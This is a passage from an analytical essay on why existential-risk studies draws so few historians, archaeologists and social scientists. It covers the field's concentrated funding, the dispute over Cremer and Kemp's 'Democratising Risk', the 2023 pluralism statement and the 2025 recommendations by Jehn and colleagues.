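On 1 December 2021, Cremer and Kemp added up the grants in Open Philanthropy's online database. The foundation had given $196 million for work on risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $37 million for projects on global catastrophic risks. AI received almost 60% of the $332 million, although some of that money went to work unrelated to existential risk. A few technology billionaires also gave money. Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute its first $10 million, and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, supported the institute's $25 million programme on AI safety.

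These figures are out of date, and they were incomplete even then. Politico reported in 2024 that the institute had raised about $665 million from cryptocurrency Buterin gave it in 2021, twice the Open Philanthropy total. The FTX Future Fund committed about $130 million in the first half of 2022 and collapsed that November. In 2024 Good Ventures, which supplies most of Open Philanthropy's money, stopped supporting several smaller causes. They made up less than 5% of its annual grants, but the decision surprised the affected organisations. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In 2026 the field still depends heavily on a few people who made their fortunes in technology.

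Funding like this can keep a discipline out without anyone rejecting its members. If most grants pay for work on AI and pandemics, an archaeologist who studies collapse will find few jobs to apply for. To show that funders also reject archaeologists, a critic would need their unsuccessful applications, which a database of grants doesn't include. Suppose a funder accepted 2 of 20 archaeologists and 20 of 200 computer scientists. Both groups would have the same 10% success rate, and the funder would support fewer archaeologists only because fewer applied.

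The Oxford institute's hiring in its last years is poor evidence of whether it kept the missing disciplines out. In 2020 Oxford's philosophy faculty, to which the institute belonged, stopped it from recruiting or raising money, so its leaders could not have hired a historian even if they had wanted one. The faculty later let the remaining contracts run out.

### The dispute over "Democratising Risk"

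Cremer and Kemp went through 28 versions of their critique and showed it to more than 20 reviewers, choosing about half of them because they were likely to disagree. When the paper came out in December 2021, Cremer wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that she and Kemp had lost friends, collaborators and mentors in arguments over whether to publish it.

According to Cremer, many effective altruists read the paper carefully and improved it. Others told her that the field was already diverse and welcomed criticism, and that there was no techno-utopian approach. She wrote that these same people, often senior scholars, then tried to prevent publication, largely because they feared that funders would take offence. She and Kemp did not know whether the fear was justified. She didn't name the scholars or say how they tried to stop the paper, so outsiders can't check this part of her account.

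Several funders answered within days. MacAskill, whose ideas the paper criticises, said it pained him that people had discouraged the authors, and he offered to find money for other in-depth critiques. One grantmaker promised not to hold the paper against its authors or their institutions when making grants. Another commenter wrote that whoever had predicted trouble from funders "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The head of EA Funds, which makes grants on behalf of donors, also offered to pay for critical work.

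Cremer agreed in the discussion that she had seen no good evidence for the senior scholars' fear, and said her own dealings with Open Philanthropy suggested the opposite. She was concerned about people lower down, who influenced junior researchers' jobs and grants and acted as though the funders would retaliate. A supervisor who doubts that a donor welcomes criticism can tell a young researcher to keep quiet, even if the donor is sincere.

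Open Philanthropy later paid for Jehn and colleagues' review, which Kemp co-wrote and which recommends more work on subjects other than AI. This is good evidence against a blacklist, but we can't tell from one grant how many people decided not to publish a criticism. In January 2023 a group of effective altruists anonymously published *Doing EA Better*, a long critique of the movement. They wrote that people who spoke openly could lose their careers and any chance of future funding. Some critics were therefore still afraid after the funders' assurances, whether or not the fear was justified.

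Some readers thought Cremer and Kemp had met resistance because their paper was weak. One commenter said it tried to cover too much and often claimed there was a case against the techno-utopian approach without making that case. The commenter also thought it ignored the best arguments for "differential technological development" (speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones), and argued that funders may stop paying for consistently bad work. Others replied that nobody should have to share a funder's conclusions to get a grant, though one pointed out that an animal-rights charity can reasonably prefer applicants who care about animals.

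This disagreement matters for the missing disciplines because someone trained to argue from case studies may seem careless to a reader who expects explicit premises and probabilities. Cremer and Kemp felt that reviewers had demanded far more evidence from them than from writers with more orthodox views. As an example, Cremer said effective altruists had adopted the rule of choosing causes by importance, neglectedness and tractability with almost no peer-reviewed research behind it. She may be right, but nobody has compared the reviews that critical and orthodox papers received.

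The episode is better evidence about how the field treats critics than about how it treats other disciplines. Both authors already worked at its leading institutes, so their experience doesn't show whether an anthropologist from outside could have found a post there.

Cremer also proposed reforms, such as breaking up the largest funding bodies, protecting whistle-blowers and opening funding decisions to scrutiny. A later essay, *How democratic is effective altruism really*, quotes her as saying she had been "entirely unsuccessful". She complained that effective altruists had held a competition for critical essays and written 253 comments on her paper, but changed nothing that mattered.

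### Specialists who already had a field

Arms-control researchers had journals, conferences and government contacts decades before Bostrom coined the term "existential risk", and had little to gain by adopting it. Jehn and colleagues think this probably explains the gaps on nuclear war and ecosystem collapse. By contrast, most debate about catastrophe from AI took place after the term existed, so people writing about AI were more likely to use it.

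Another proposed explanation for the shortage of research on asteroids and comets is that astronomers have found a catastrophic impact to be unlikely any time soon, and that its effects would resemble those of a supervolcano or a nuclear winter. Someone who already studies how to grow food without sunlight may see little reason to write separately about asteroids.

Climate science is also much older than existential-risk studies, yet existential-risk researchers have written a great deal about climate change. Having an older research community of their own can explain why climate scientists and nuclear strategists stayed in their fields, but not why existential-risk researchers have written so much more about climate change than about nuclear war.

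Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh reported in *Working together to face humanity's greatest threats* (2018) that two older organisations, the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, had widened their work to include other global catastrophic risks. Specialists can become interested in the larger subject without leaving their own community.

### Do historians and social scientists avoid the future?

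Many historians think prediction is no part of their job. The philosopher and historian R. G. Collingwood wrote in *The Idea of History* (1946) that historians should know the past, not the future, and that any who claimed to foresee events had misunderstood their subject. The anthropologist Arjun Appadurai complained in *The Future as Cultural Fact* (2013) that his discipline's idea of culture had directed it towards the past and left the future largely to economists.

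Other scholars have urged colleagues in their own fields to consider the long-term future or extreme disasters. In *The History Manifesto* (2014), Jo Guldi and David Armitage urged historians to study longer periods and use them to discuss the future, although other historians disputed their claim that the profession had retreated from the long term. In *Worst Cases* (2006), the sociologist Lee Clarke argued that people should think about what is possible as well as what is probable. He wanted social scientists to take extreme disasters seriously even without a reliable forecast.

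Scholars also have a professional reason for caution. Claire Craig, a British science adviser whom Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh quote, observed that politicians worry about failing to act when they should have, while scientists may worry more about reporting a finding that isn't robust. A historian who gives a 2% chance of permanent collapse risks her reputation because she can't support the number with archival evidence, though an existential-risk researcher may gain readers by offering the same number.

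These statements show that some disciplines discourage forecasting, but none comes from a scholar explaining why they declined to work on existential risk. Someone would need to ask people who turned down invitations. Specialists in international relations gave probabilities in the 2024 survey on nuclear war, which is evidence against a general refusal.

Some scholars may avoid the topic of extinction because of how they define their subject. Jehn and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which McLaughlin examined why writers on climate justice rarely discuss existential risk. McLaughlin concluded that their work already rests on the idea of preventing the worst outcomes of climate change. For example, a philosopher who works out who should pay to prevent severe warming is trying to avert the conditions that would make extinction a concern.

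### Relevant work under other names

Researchers at the University of Helsinki study shocks to the world's food supply large enough to interest existential-risk researchers. Other groups examine what would happen if harvests failed in several major grain-producing regions at once. Jehn and colleagues say such work can be hard to find because its authors frame it differently and don't cite existential-risk research. They also list terms that other communities use for overlapping subjects, including "polycrisis", "systemic risk" and "derailment risk".

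A database may not show whether existential-risk researchers are unaware of the Helsinki studies or use them in work it doesn't cover. Jehn and colleagues' search missed an article by Kallenborn and Ackerman on who might deliberately cause a global catastrophe, possibly because the catalogue had no full text to search. It also missed a BBC article by Kemp on the same subject, because newspapers and broadcasters don't give their articles the digital identifiers that academic publishers use.

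Sundaram and Mani note that existential-risk researchers also share work informally in Google Documents. A sociologist outside the field can't cite a document that nobody has sent her, so this practice keeps outsiders out even if nobody intends it to, and it favours people who already have friends in the field.

Institutions can be overlooked in the same way. Sundaram and Mani found no institution in Asia or Africa that explicitly focuses on existential or global catastrophic risk. Yet Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh had listed Kyoto University's Global Survivability Institute, founded in 2013, among the field's new centres. Whether Asia has such an institution may depend on whether "survivability" counts as the same subject.

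### Attempts at repair

The explanations overlap, but each calls for a different remedy:

| Why specialists may be missing | What might help |
|---|---|
| Funders or employers turn them away | More funders, open competitions for jobs, protection for critics |
| They already have a field of their own | Joint projects, and articles in the journals they read |
| They distrust forecasts of extinction | Questions they can answer without giving a probability |
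| Existential-risk researchers don't find their work | Shared terms, bibliographies and freely available papers |

Currie and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote their introduction for one of the earliest attempts to broaden the field, a special issue of the journal *Futures*. Most of its 14 articles came from the first Cambridge Conference on Catastrophic Risk. The Templeton World Charity Foundation was the main funder, so the organisers didn't depend on effective altruists for most of the money. The articles covered criminal prosecutions after disasters, urban planning in South Korea, chemical weapons and the representation of future generations in British politics. One group argued that speculation about general AI was premature and distracted people from problems with existing systems. The editors replied that the field had room for work on both.

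The issue had some lasting results. Its papers on boring apocalypses and on critical systems gave researchers two alternatives to a list of hazards. The contributors who wrote about future generations set up a parliamentary group on the subject in January 2018. But none of the 14 articles was a work of history or archaeology.

In *Seven Questions for Existential Risk Studies*, Sundaram, Maas and Beard (2022) asked researchers to consider what kind of field they wanted. They described the field as at a crossroads, because the risks were becoming more urgent just as governments had begun to pay attention. Their questions concern existential-risk studies as a community, as a science and as an effort to change the world. Separating community from science is useful here because a field can recruit anthropologists and still reject ethnography as science. According to Jehn and colleagues, the paper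 also discusses the consequences of concentrating so much of the field in a few organisations.

In May 2023 the Oxford and Cambridge institutes held a four-day workshop on pluralism. Eighteen researchers then signed the *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (Futerman et al., 2023), which Gideon Futerman coordinated and mostly wrote. It lists six neglected areas: science and technology studies, political science, peace and conflict studies, archaeology, anthropology and sociology. History and area studies are not on the list. The signatories included Thorstad and Anders Sandberg of the Oxford institute, so they were not all from the Cambridge centre or hostile to the founding approach.

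Their main argument was that when evidence is lacking and several sets of assumptions are about equally reasonable, a field that relies on only one may miss the danger, so researchers should hedge by exploring many. They also argued that people with different ethical views could form broader political coalitions, and that a few funders should not decide which approaches survive.

The signatories disagreed about what this would mean in practice. Their footnotes record disputes over how much probabilistic forecasts matter, how much evidence a single case study provides, and whether we can learn about existential catastrophes from smaller ones. Social scientists who distrust forecasts would therefore find some allies already in the field.

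One reader on the Effective Altruism Forum found the praise of pluralism too vague and wanted a list of the views that deserved more attention and those that should stay marginal. The signatories had met half of this request by naming disciplines, but they didn't say which existing work should lose money to pay for the new work. Another reader said that if differences were really a strength, the field should also want more homophobes and Trump supporters. He suspected the real aim was to fold effective altruism into left-wing environmentalism. A signatory answered that the text was about the whole field and a range of methods, and contained nothing of the kind. The signatories did ask for more geographic, social, cultural, gender and racial diversity but not political diversity. The objector was right to notice this omission, but it has no bearing on whether archaeologists have useful evidence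 about collapse.

A commenter who knew the Cambridge centre's internal discussions said that some unorthodox groups are much louder than others, so outsiders hear mainly from them and overlook quieter dissenters. A field could then become more pluralistic in name while mostly replacing one dominant group with another.

The Oxford institute closed eleven months after the workshop. The statement set no targets, so nobody can say whether its signatories kept their commitment.

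In 2025, Jehn and colleagues made more specific recommendations:

- Hold more conferences, including outside Britain and the United States, and bring people from different research clusters together in regular workshops.
- Consider founding an open-access journal, and move more work from forums into journals or public archives.
- Use "global catastrophic risk" as the field's usual name, because "existential risk" has too many other meanings.
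- Publish regular assessments modelled on those of the UN's climate panel.
- Pay for mentoring, regional research centres and researchers outside the countries that now dominate the field.

A dedicated journal would make the field's work easier to find but could also isolate the field further. Jehn and colleagues recognise this risk and suggest that researchers might do better to publish in other fields' journals. A clearer name for the field would help with searches, but it wouldn't give a nuclear historian a new reason to use the term. Their advice on regional centres addresses exclusion more directly, but it depends on funders they don't control.

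The same few people have been inviting other disciplines in for years. Maas contributed to the *Futures* issue, helped write the seven questions and signed the statement. Jehn also signed it and then led the review, which Sundaram co-wrote. It is hard to tell how many people from those disciplines have accepted.

### The costs of breadth

Futerman and colleagues admitted that pluralism takes time and money that could go to other work. They also expected it to cause more conflict and make it harder for researchers to agree quickly on priorities. Researchers who believe AI might cause a catastrophe within five years have reason to hesitate before spending two of those years agreeing on what counts as evidence.

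Breadth also makes it harder for people to understand one another. A project with three disciplines has three pairs that need to learn each other's terms, and a project with eight has 28. Similarly, one reader of *Democratising Risk* complained that the paper was hard to engage with properly because it moved between expected value, democracy and particular risk estimates.

Collaboration can also stay shallow, as in the many papers that mention existential risk only in passing. A supply-chain researcher who adds a paragraph on extinction to a study makes the field look more diverse, but may never have spoken to anyone who works on extinction.

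Jehn and colleagues think food-security researchers have done better. They combine climate models, engineering, nutrition and economics because they need all of them to work out how to feed people after a catastrophe. This shared practical problem helped bring the disciplines together, but it did not bring in a wide range of people. About 85% of the authors in this area are men.
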